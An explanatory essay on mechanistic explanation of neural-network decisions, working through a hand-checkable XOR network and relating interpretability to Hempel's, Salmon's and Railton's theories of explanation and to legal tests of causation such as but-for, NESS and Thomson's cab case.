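# Mechanistic explanation of AI decisions and its precedents in the philosophy of science and law

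## Neural networks and what it means to explain one

A mechanistic explanation of a decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an account of which parts of the system produced it, what each part did and how the parts worked together. Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of explanation since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in relation to physics, biology and neuroscience. Courts face a related problem when they decide what caused a harm. The AI systems that now write text and recognise images are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic process, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps by adjusting them on examples.

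*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every number a neural network uses or computes, and it attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to "complexity" rather than "opacity". Researchers can also change any of those numbers and run the network again. Yet its makers often cannot say why it gave one answer and not another. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasted this with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When an AI system summarises a financial document, Amodei wrote, its makers have no precise idea why it chooses certain words over others. When they look inside, they find "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

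### How a neural network computes

The basic unit is the neuron, which by now has little in common with the biological cell except the name. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe it as a small calculation. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with one further constant, the bias. It then passes the total through a simple function, and the single number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

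activation = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b)

A larger input raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative, while an input with a weight near zero hardly matters. The function f is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. The function must be nonlinear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, and a thousand neurons in sequence could then do no more than one.

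Engineers arrange neurons in layers. The input (for example, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) goes to the first layer, the activations of the first layer go to the second, and so on until the last layer gives the output. The layers in between are called "hidden" only because they are neither input nor output.

Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random ones, which make the network useless. A training program runs the network on an example, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and works out for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. That rate is the weight's gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

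new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Training repeats this over many examples. Simon and colleagues list four inputs to the process: an architecture (the arrangement of the neurons), data, a task that defines the loss, and the learning rule just given. People choose these inputs but not the resulting weights, which is why Amodei, borrowing a colleague's phrase, describes these systems as grown more than built.

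A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words, and computes which piece is likely to come next. Its parts include attention heads, which score the earlier pieces of the text and carry information from the high-scoring ones to the piece the model is processing.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Jurafsky and Martin work through a network, which they take from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, that is small enough to check by hand. It has two yes/no inputs, x1 and x2, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. They feed two hidden neurons:

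h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The output combines the two:

y = h1 − 2 × h2

For the input (1,1), the total for h1 is 2 and the total for h2 is 1. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. For (0,0), the total for h1 is 0 and the total for h2 is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output is again 0. The outputs for all four possible inputs are as follows.

| x1 | x2 | total for h1 | h1 | total for h2 | h2 | y |
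|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the early type cannot compute it. That neuron outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To output 0 for (0,0) it needs b ≤ 0, and to output 0 for (1,1) it needs w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. But to output 1 for (1,0) and (0,1) it needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so no values of w1, w2 and b satisfy all four conditions.

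We can find out what h2 contributes with an intervention, a change made to one variable alone to see what else changes as a result. If we hold h2 at 0 for the input (1,1) and leave everything else as it was, the output changes from 0 to 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. Doing the same for any of the other three inputs changes nothing, because h2 is already 0. If we instead hold h1 at 0 for the input (1,0), the output drops from 1 to 0. So h1 counts how many inputs are on, while h2 comes on only when both are, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count.

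### A rule, a trace and an account of the parts

Someone who asks for an explanation of this network could receive any of three things, and it is easy to take one for another.

The simplest explanation is the rule that y is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It is true and predicts every output. Philosophers would call it a purely phenomenal model, which, according to the definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), covers a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not its relevant internal causal structure. A second network, with hidden neurons k1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and k2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and output y = k1 + k2, obeys the same rule, so inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish it from the first. But k1 is active only when the first input alone is on, and k2 only when the second alone is on, so this network does no counting or cancelling. For the input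 (1,1) both neurons are 0, and holding either at 0 makes no difference. Even within the first network, multiplying the weights into h1 by any positive number and dividing the weight out of it by the same number leaves every output unchanged, so infinitely many sets of weights produce this rule.

The next candidate explanation is a full trace, the complete record of every number a network computes between an input and its output. Each row of the table above is a full trace. Full traces distinguish the two networks because their hidden neurons hold different numbers. But the row for (1,1) shows only that h2 is 1. It doesn't show that h2 stays at 0 for every other input, or that the output would have been 2 without h2, because those facts are about other runs. A reader who also has the weights can work them out, which takes a minute for a network this small.

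The last thing, the account of counting and cancelling, explains what each part does. It describes a mechanism, meaning parts whose activities and arrangement together produce the behaviour. It is shorter than the four traces and also covers cases outside the table, such as what happens when h2 fails.

In a large network, getting from the trace to an account of the parts takes much longer, which raises the question of whether anyone needs to do it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that they do. A whole language model could in principle be written out as a single giant mathematical function, but they argue that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They call a related mistake the "Re-description Fallacy", which is trying to settle what a model can do by pointing out that it only multiplies matrices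 or predicts the next word. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a more generous view, on which a network's computations, outputs and intermediate activations together already constitute an explanation of how it reached its result. The two positions are closer than they look, because the second is about computations over the representations that the network has learned, and a researcher still has to discover what those are. The remaining dispute is whether an explanation that nobody has yet extracted counts as one. Millière and Buckner seem to be right as far as a person who wants to know why a system decided as it did is concerned, since that person could have the file without understanding it.

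A more worrying possibility is that no short account exists. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that researchers had a complete description of their image-recognition networks and still could not say how one of them told a cat from a dog. They argued that understanding has so far always required a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose, while nobody knows of a comparably short set for Go. A network that recognises objects has stored many particular facts about the world (balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them), and such facts can't be compressed into a few rules. This is a serious argument against a short account of everything a large network does. It has less force against an account of one behaviour at a time, which may draw on only a little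 of what the network has stored. Lillicrap and Kording also allowed that a meaningful understanding of such networks may eventually be possible.

The example also came with its parts already identified. Identifying the parts of a large model is an open problem. Neurons and attention heads often don't match any single function, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). However, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis from October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimates that most neurons in recent language models have one main function.

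### Looking back and looking inside

In 1984 the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation. An etiological explanation cites the earlier causes that brought something about. A constitutive explanation describes the parts inside a system whose organised activity makes up its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both with a balloon that expands over a heater. The etiological explanation is that the temperature rose, and the constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside move faster on average and so press harder on the skin. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has an example closer to neural networks, the human memory for particular events. An etiological explanation would describe how children develop such a memory, while a constitutive one would describe how a brain stores an event.

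"How does the system do this?" is a constitutive question, and the account of counting and cancelling answers it for the two-input network. "Why did training produce such a system?" is an etiological question. Jurafsky and Martin set their network's weights by hand, so it has no training history, but part of one is easy to construct. Suppose that every weight is already in place except v, the weight from h2 to the output, which starts at −1, and let the loss be the square of the error. On the input (1,1) the output is 2 + v, which is 1 at the start, and the correct answer is 0. The loss is (2 + v)², its gradient is 2 × (2 + v) = 2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step moves v to −1.2. The output falls to 0.8. Each further step on this example removes another fifth of the remaining error, so v approaches −2.

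The other three inputs have no influence on v, because h2 is 0 for each of them and the gradient is therefore 0. So v ends up near −2 because the training data contained the case (1,1) with the answer 0. Without that case, v would have stayed at −1 and the network would answer 1 when both inputs are on. The trained network and the handwritten one now work in the same way, so a single constitutive explanation fits both, but their etiological explanations have nothing in common. Knowing where a system came from is therefore not enough to establish how it works, or vice versa.

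The code that defines and trains an object-recognising network can run to fewer than 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights, so Lillicrap and Kording advised neuroscientists to ask how a brain learns to work before asking how it works. The etiological question has turned out to be harder than this advice suggests. Simon and colleagues, who want a physics-like theory of training, acknowledge that the four ingredients interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways and that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error. Being able to read the short training code doesn't settle why it yields one mechanism and not another, as with the two networks that share a rule.

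People ask "Why this output?" about a decision, but the question is ambiguous. There are three correct explanations of why the trained network answered 0 to (1,1): (1) the second input was on, and with it off the answer would have been 1; (2) h2 came on and cancelled the count; and (3) training on that very case drove v towards −2. Only the second describes what happened inside the network; the first refers to the input and the third to the training data. Investigators of real incidents want more than one of these explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's inquiries into misbehaviour by its models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision, and that the interpretability team also needs to anticipate how future training will shape a model's conduct.

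## From laws to causal processes, 1948 to 1984

Salmon's distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation came out of a long dispute over a simpler idea, that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) set out the version that later philosophers debated. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, a chapter of his 1989 history of the subject, Salmon could recall only one major critical article from the ten years after the paper appeared.

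### Explanation as deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim began with a thermometer. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. They called the sentence that describes this event the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. The explanans contains statements of particular conditions (C) and general laws (L), and the explanandum (E) follows from them:

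- C1: The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- C2: Someone puts it quickly into hot water.
- L1: Glass and mercury both expand as they warm, and mercury expands considerably more.
- L2: Glass conducts heat poorly.
- E: The mercury column first drops and then rises.

The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra space. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than the tube did, so the column rises.

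An explanation of this kind must meet four conditions. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain at least one general law that the deduction needs. The explanans must also be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and its sentences must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans, but then a correct explanation could become incorrect when new evidence came in. They thought it more sensible to say that such an explanation had never been correct. Hempel later named the model "deductive-nomological"; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law. The model covers explanations of laws as well as events. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies can be deduced from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth.

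The model depends heavily on the concept of a law, which has no generally accepted definition. Salmon compared two sentences that he supposed to be true: no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. They have the same logical form, but the gold sentence is true only by accident, while the uranium sentence states a law, because a chain reaction would start long before a sphere reached that size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel admitted in 1965 that the problem had proved "highly recalcitrant".

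Hempel and Oppenheim were willing to call their explanations causal, but in their model, saying that certain conditions caused an event meant only that, according to general laws, events of that kind occur whenever conditions of that kind do. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected in 1962 that people can explain things adequately without citing laws, as when someone says that the inkwell tipped over because his knee hit the desk. Hempel replied that the speaker tacitly claims that some law connects such knocks with such spills. Without that claim, Hempel thought, the speaker would only be reporting that one event followed another.

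If a deduction explains an event afterwards, it could have predicted the event beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same structure and differ only in whether people already know the event has happened. They held that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it could have supported a prediction. By that standard, "the car overturned because a tyre blew out" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

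### Statistical explanation

Many laws give only probabilities, and Hempel extended the model to them in 1962 and 1965. In his main example, as Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, reconstructs it, John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Suppose that 95% of such patients do. The explanation is then:

P(quick recovery | infection and penicillin) = 0.95

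Jones had the infection and took penicillin.

Therefore, with probability 0.95, Jones recovered quickly.

Hempel called this an inductive-statistical explanation. The premises don't entail the recovery, but they give good reason to expect it.

Some strains of streptococcus resist penicillin. If Jones had one of these, and only 5% of such patients recover quickly, a second argument with equally true premises makes the same recovery very improbable. Adding premises can reverse an argument from probabilities in this way, though it can never make a valid deduction invalid. Hempel therefore added a "requirement of maximal specificity". Roughly, if people know that the case belongs to some narrower group, the probability for that group must be the same as the one in the explanation. (He exempted groups whose definition already includes the outcome, such as infected patients who recovered quickly,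 because otherwise no explanation would pass.) Whether a statistical explanation is acceptable therefore depends on what people know at the time. This was a considerable concession, because Hempel and Oppenheim had insisted on truth in 1948 so that an explanation would not stop counting as one when new evidence arrived.

Hempel also required a statistical explanation to make the outcome highly probable. Scriven's case of paresis, a late form of syphilis, is a counterexample. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, but only about a quarter of them do. The untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis, yet a doctor who knew of the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not develop it.

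Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, dropped the requirement altogether. He imagined a herbicide that lowers a milkweed plant's chance of surviving the next 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05. If a sprayed plant is still alive a day later, the explanation is that it had a 0.05 chance of surviving and, by chance, did. On Railton's view, a scientist deduces the probability of the event from the laws and then adds that the event happened. If the process is truly random, there is nothing more to know about why this plant survived and its neighbour died. If Railton is right, as he seems to be, an explanation need not give anyone a reason to expect the outcome.

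### The flagpole, the barometer and the pills

Paresis is a case of explanation without prediction. The more damaging cases for Hempel were deductions that meet all four 1948 conditions but explain nothing.

The best known of them comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Take a flagpole 10 metres high, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle:

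10 ÷ 0.577 = 17.3 metres

This explains the length of the shadow. But anyone who knows the length of the shadow can run the calculation backwards:

17.3 × 0.577 = 10 metres

The second deduction uses the same law and is just as valid, but the shadow's length of 17.3 metres does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Explanation has a direction that the four conditions fail to capture.

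The barometer raises a different problem. Suppose that, as a matter of strict law, a storm follows every sharp fall in a barometer's reading. The fall and the law then entail the storm, but the fall doesn't explain it, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Requiring an explanation to cite earlier conditions wouldn't help, since the barometer falls before the storm. This case refutes one half of the thesis about prediction, that every sound prediction could serve as an explanation. The tides refute it too, because long before Newton, sailors could predict them from the position and phase of the moon but couldn't explain them. Hempel came to regard this half of the thesis as an open question.

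Salmon's own counterexample was the case of John Jones, a man who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who regularly takes these pills avoids pregnancy, so it follows that Jones will. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are irrelevant because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Salmon granted that technical repairs can keep such cases out of the deductive model, but he considered the problem more acute for statistical explanations. If most people recover from an illness anyway, most of those who take a useless remedy will recover as well.

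### Salmon's causal processes

Salmon first tried to define relevance in terms of probability. A man's chance of becoming pregnant is the same whether or not he takes birth control pills, so the pills are irrelevant. By 1984, when he published *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, he had concluded that statistics were not enough. In *Causality and Explanation*, Salmon (1997) illustrates the problem with an example he credits to Ellis Crasnow. A businesswoman usually takes the 8:00 bus and makes herself instant coffee at the office. On some days she takes the 7:00 bus, and a colleague from another site meets her and there is freshly brewed coffee. Statistically, the early bus looks like a common cause of the colleague's arrival and the fresh coffee, but it causes neither, because her secretary arranged the meeting by telephone the day before.

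The bus has no physical connection to the coffee, and Salmon based his theory on such connections. Hempel had described explanation as showing that events fit into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws, but Salmon wanted explanations to show how events fit into a "causal nexus" of causal processes and their interactions.

A process, in Salmon's sense, is anything that keeps some consistency of character through space and time, such as a flying baseball, a pulse of light or a moving shadow. Only some processes carry causal influence. Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, illustrates the difference with a spotlight that rotates in the centre of a circular building. A pulse of light that passes through a red filter on its way to the wall stays red until it arrives. The spot of light travelling around the wall also turns red where a filter is held against the wall, but it is white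 again as soon as it moves on. Salmon called such a local change a mark. A causal process can transmit a mark, meaning that a change made at one point remains at later points without further intervention. The spot cannot do this, so it is a "pseudo process".

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found a flaw in this test. Suppose someone puts a red lens on the lamp an instant before the spot reaches the filter on the wall. The spot turns red at the filter and remains red afterwards, so it appears to transmit a mark. To exclude this case, Salmon had to add that the process would have stayed as it was if nobody had marked it, which made his definition of a causal process depend on a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

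A causal interaction occurs when two causal processes meet and each changes the other in a way that lasts. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, gives the example of two cars that collide and drive on with bent fenders. Two beams of light that cross do not interact, because each continues unchanged afterward.

Salmon could now distinguish etiological from constitutive explanation in physical terms. Etiological explanations cover the part of the past from which an influence could have reached the event without travelling faster than light, and constitutive ones cover the region that the event occupies.

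This theory handles the barometer well because processes run from the falling air pressure to both the instrument and the storm. The flagpole is harder because, as Salmon acknowledged, the ability to transmit marks does not distinguish earlier from later. The theory therefore needs a separate account of the direction from cause to effect.

### Chalk on the cue ball

The pills were the harder case. Jones swallowed them and they interacted with his body, so they belong to the network of processes and interactions in his past. Hitchcock offered a cleaner example. A pool player puts blue chalk on her cue and strikes the cue ball, which hits the eight ball and sends it into the corner pocket. Her stroke gave the cue ball momentum and left a blue spot on it. Both changes are marks, and the ball carried both across the table. Only the momentum helps explain why the eight ball went in. But an explanation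 of Salmon's kind describes only the moving cue, the moving balls and their collisions, and doesn't single out either property.

Hitchcock concluded that an explanation must specify which earlier properties the outcome depended on. The eight ball would have gone in without the blue spot, but not without the momentum. He pointed to James Woodward's proposal that explanations must show what would have happened if things had been different, which Woodward later developed into a theory of interventions.

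Salmon had meanwhile given up marks. He wanted a definition that did not depend on what would have happened otherwise, and the mark test had other faults. If an overhanging branch dents the roof of a moving truck, the truck's shadow changes shape and keeps the new shape, so the shadow wrongly qualifies as a causal process. Following the philosopher Phil Dowe, Salmon turned to conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose totals stay constant in a closed system. He redefined a causal process as the path of an object that transmits a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction as a crossing of paths at which objects exchange one. This definition settles some cases. If a baseball and a nitrogen molecule strike a window at almost the same moment, only the baseball has enough momentum to account for the flying glass.

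Tracing conserved quantities doesn't solve the relevance problem. The cue ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and electric charge, all of which are conserved, but only its linear momentum matters to where the eight ball ends up. In 1997 Salmon conceded that Hitchcock's criticism "is sound". He now held that an explanation needs both statistical relevance and connecting processes. The problem is serious for any system with many connected parts, including neural networks, because a complete map of the connections doesn't show which properties of the parts made a difference.

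### Railton's ideal explanatory text

Hempel and Salmon described explanations far more elaborate than the ones people give. Someone who asks why a Geiger counter is clicking may hear only that the rock beside it contains uranium, an answer that cites no law and leaves out nearly all the physics. Railton didn't want to dismiss such answers, and in his 1981 paper he compared them with an ideal explanatory text, the complete account of why the event occurred. For an event with deterministic causes, this text would cover every link in the causal network that led to it, describe the mechanisms in full detail and derive all the laws involved from theory, and it would do this at every level of analysis. Railton called it "the whole story". It would be infinitely long if time had no beginning or were infinitely divisible.

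Nobody could write such a text, and Railton didn't think that anyone should try. He argued that scientists aim to be able to produce any part of it. They divide the work among themselves, so a chemist may take no interest in how the reagents in the laboratory came into being, while a cosmologist studies their origin. Actual explanations supply portions of the text, or at least some information about it, and the more they reveal, the better they are. The answer about uranium reveals one central feature. Explaining a blue lobster as the result of a very rare random mutation reveals more, because it identifies the process and indicates that chance was involved and roughly how small the chance was.

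The content of the text depends only on the facts, but how much of it to tell depends on the audience. In *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, Lloyd and Anderson (1993) describe how Salmon later used Railton's idea against philosophers who wanted to account for explanation entirely in terms of context and interests.

Railton admitted that he had no theory of the kind of information he was talking about, and that his definition lets in some silly cases. For example, telling someone who asks why an atom decayed that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long counts as a very slight explanation. A deeper problem is that the text contains whatever the event causally depended on, so its contents are only as definite as the notion of causal dependence, which Hitchcock found missing from Salmon's theory. Without a good account of dependence, nobody can say what a complete explanation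 would have to include, or why the blue chalk should be left out of the text for the eight ball.

Railton kept deductions from laws central to the text, but he thought it implausible to treat everything scientists write about mechanisms as inessential. For example, physicists who explain why a nucleus emits an alpha particle solve the equation and also describe the nucleus as a well from which the particle escapes by tunnelling through a barrier.

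The flagpole and the barometer support him. In both cases the deduction is already complete, and more laws or greater precision would not turn it into an explanation. Requiring the laws to be causal would not fix the 1948 model, because Hempel had explained causation in terms of laws. A defender would need an independent account of causation to pick out the right laws, which is what the critics were asking for. The gaps in Salmon's theory don't make Hempel's any stronger, because the counterexamples don't rely on Salmon's theory. They show that a person can derive an outcome from true laws, or predict it correctly every time, and still be unable to explain it.

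## Proving causes in court, from 1959

Courts have to decide what caused a harm even when nobody can fully explain how it happened, and they usually have to select one or two causes from many. Salmon's account of causal processes gives little help with this selection, since every process that influenced an event is part of its explanation. In 1959 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré addressed the problem in *Causation in the Law*.

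Lawyers usually divide causation in two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* separates the causally relevant conditions of a harm, or "causes-in-fact", from the grounds for limiting responsibility, which lawyers discuss as "proximate cause". The usual test for a cause-in-fact is the but-for test, under which the claimant must show that the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's wrongful act. Fordham's *Causation in the Tort of Negligence* (2003) considers this test perfectly adequate when there is one potential cause and one defendant, but too simplistic when there are several.

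### Causes and mere conditions

Even in simple cases, the but-for test counts far too many conditions as causes. A house fire started by a dropped match would not have happened without the match, but it also would not have happened without oxygen, dry timber or the factory that made the match. Many American legal scholars of the early twentieth century concluded that once a condition passed the test, no factual question remained. In their view, a judge who then named one condition as the legal cause was really deciding who should pay.

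Hart and Honoré disagreed. They argued that people routinely distinguish causes from mere conditions, even when nobody's liability is at stake, and that two principles guide them.

One is abnormality. Oxygen is present in houses that burn and in houses that don't, so people treat it as a condition and the dropped match as the cause. But if a factory keeps oxygen out of a process and a fire starts after a leak lets it in, the oxygen is abnormal and an investigator would call it the cause. Custom and duty also help determine what is normal. When flowers die for lack of water, people blame the gardener's failure to water them, though the neighbours didn't water them either.

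The other principle is voluntary action. Suppose A throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken, B deliberately pours petrol on the flames just as they are dying down, and the forest burns. It would not have burned without the cigarette, but B caused the fire, because people don't normally trace a harm back through someone else's free and deliberate act. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, they would trace the fire to A.

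According to Lipton, in *Causation Outside Law*, Hart and Honoré claimed that which factors carry legal responsibility is often a matter of fact, not legal policy, and that the factual basis is this everyday distinction. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, gives their description of everyday judgment some support, drawing on experimental psychology to find both principles empirically well founded. This doesn't fully answer the sceptics, because a judgment that nearly everyone shares can still depend on norms about who ought to do what. The gardener, for example, is to blame only if watering the flowers was the gardener's job. Hart and Honoré are more convincing when they deny that judges simply choose a cause to suit the result they want, since a judge who called the oxygen the cause of an ordinary house fire would be making a mistake anyone could recognise.

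### Two fires

The but-for test can also exclude causes that it should include. Suppose two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either alone would have burned it down. If one fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house. Under the but-for test, then, neither fire caused the damage, even though the house would still be standing if neither had reached it.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test. A cause, he argued, is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS for short. Let H stand for the other conditions, such as wooden walls and nobody there to put the fire out. The test then works as follows:

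- A and H together are enough to burn the house down.
- H alone is not enough.
- So A is a necessary element of the sufficient set {A, H}, and fire A is a cause.

The same steps with {B, H} show that fire B is also a cause. The but-for test fails because it starts from everything that was present, {A, B, H}, and neither fire is necessary in that set. The two tests agree when there is only one fire.

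According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Hart and Honoré had already developed a test largely identical to Wright's, and Wright also drew on the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

Wright's NESS test identifies causes but doesn't settle who should pay. In *Economics 319*, course notes built around a 1927 American case about railway sparks, Whitney asks students whether they would award damages if the second fire came from lightning, and then if it came from someone else's negligence. Under the NESS test, the railway's fire is a cause in both cases. A court could still excuse the railway in the lightning case, on the ground that the owner would have lost the house even if everyone had behaved properly.

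Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars think Wright improved on Hart and Honoré, but question what kind of sufficiency the test needs. If a set of conditions is sufficient whenever the effect follows from it by the laws of nature, the flagpole problem returns, and the shadow would count as a cause of the pole's height.

A similar difficulty arises if fire B arrives an hour after fire A has reduced the house to ash. Wright can exclude B by adding to H the condition that the house must still be standing when the fire arrives, which B's set does not meet. But only someone who already knows how fires destroy houses would know to add this condition. The test is therefore best understood as a way of applying causal knowledge, and it can't replace that knowledge.

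This kind of redundancy also matters for neural networks. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an output, a researcher who switches them off one at a time will see no change and may wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

### The unidentified cab

With the two fires, everyone knows what happened, and the difficulty is how to define a cause. More often the definition is clear but the facts are missing. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (Massachusetts, 1945), Mrs. Smith had evidence that a negligently driven bus on Main Street had harmed her and that the defendant held the only franchise for a bus line there. The court thought "the mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim but did not accept this as proof.

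The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, invented a simpler version. A cab weaves across the road at night, and Mrs. Smith swerves into a parked car and breaks both legs. She can see that it is a cab but not its colour. The town has two cab companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab runs six out of every ten cabs on the road that night. The probability that a red cab caused the accident is therefore 0.6. Most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay, even though a claimant in a civil case needs to show only that her claim is more probable than not, and Mrs. Smith seems to meet that standard.

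They often say that "individualized" evidence is missing. Thomson proposed that what they want is evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute, and she described several ways of supplying it:

- A witness says that the cab looked red. If it was red, its colour explains why it looked red to the witness.
- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, which became a drunken brawl. The party would explain why a red cab caused the accident.
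- Shortly afterwards a red cab crashes into a parked car four blocks further on, and its driver seems drunk. The drinking would explain both crashes.

The share of red cabs on the road has no such connection with this accident. Thomson accepted some statistical evidence. If an employer rejects a black applicant and its workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both facts, so the workforce figures count as individualised evidence. She also pointed out that the evidence in the real bus case contained no statistics, and she suggested that the court found a causal connection lacking.

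Why the connection should matter is harder to explain, since a probability of 0.6 already exceeds what the law requires. Thomson's answer begins with a lottery in which Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets. Alfred concludes that Bert will lose, which has a probability of 0.95, and Bert does lose. Alfred still did not know this beforehand, and would not have known it even with a million tickets, because it was just luck that his belief turned out true. In a second case, Alice learns that the ticket seller tore up Bertha's only stub before the draw, and concludes that Bertha will lose. Tearing up the stub causes Bertha to lose, so Alice's reason guarantees that her belief is true.

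A jury's verdict imposes a penalty or a debt on someone, and Thomson thought people reasonably want it to rest on more than luck. She imagined a murder trial in which Tice fired 95 pellets at a man and Simonson, acting independently, fired 5. One pellet killed him, and nobody can tell whose it was. A jury that convicted Tice of murder on the figures alone would have good reason to believe he was guilty, but if the verdict was correct, that would be luck. A civil jury needs less confidence, but on her view it must still think it more probable than not that some fact before it guarantees the defendant's liability.

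Defenders of statistical evidence reply that individualised evidence is often worse. Thomson discusses two of them, Michael Saks and Robert Kidd, who hold that "all information is really probability information". If another town has equal numbers of red and green cabs, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 55% of the time says that the cab was red, the probability that it was red is 55%. A court that accepts this witness but rejects the 60% figure from the cab count accepts the weaker case and will make more mistakes.

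Thomson conceded that eyewitnesses can be less reliable, and her argument doesn't depend on their accuracy. But she then has to explain why a fairer kind of verdict is worth the additional errors, a question she called "very hard". A more practical argument for her view is that, if the count of cabs were enough, Red Cab would pay for every accident with an unidentified cab and Green Cab would pay for none, although green cabs would probably cause about four in ten of them.

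### Benzene and asbestos

A claimant who blames a chemical for a disease may first have to prove that the chemical can cause it, whereas no one disputes that cabs can cause accidents. *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc* (2011), a decision of the First Circuit, a United States federal appeals court, gives the standard definitions. General causation exists when a substance can cause a disease, and specific causation exists when exposure to it caused a particular claimant's disease.

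Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had worked with products containing benzene since 1973. In 2004 doctors diagnosed him with acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), a form of acute myeloid leukaemia that between two and four people per million develop each year. Milward's toxicologist estimated that a study would need hundreds of thousands of highly exposed workers and as many controls to give a statistically significant answer about benzene and APL.

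The toxicologist therefore combined five kinds of evidence. Benzene was known to cause AML in general. All types of AML probably start with damage to the same kind of stem cell. Substances that the body makes from benzene damage the chromosomes of such cells. Two of these substances also inhibit topoisomerase II, an enzyme that keeps chromosomes in order, and some chemotherapy drugs that inhibit it cause APL. Finally, a few studies of workers had found more APL among those exposed to benzene, though the difference was not statistically significant.

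The trial judge excluded this testimony because scientists had not agreed on the origin of APL, different classes of inhibitors were associated with different leukaemias, and the studies of workers were weak. The First Circuit reversed the decision, holding that the judge had treated each piece of evidence as if it had to prove the case alone, when the toxicologist had reasoned from all the evidence together to the best explanation. It held that the jury should decide whether the toxicologist's opinion was correct.

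The evidence about mechanism helped to get the testimony admitted, but the account of the mechanism was far from complete. The First Circuit first wrote that benzene was known to cause the type of chromosomal damage characteristic of APL, then weakened this in an errata sheet to "the general types of cellular damage that are known to cause APL".

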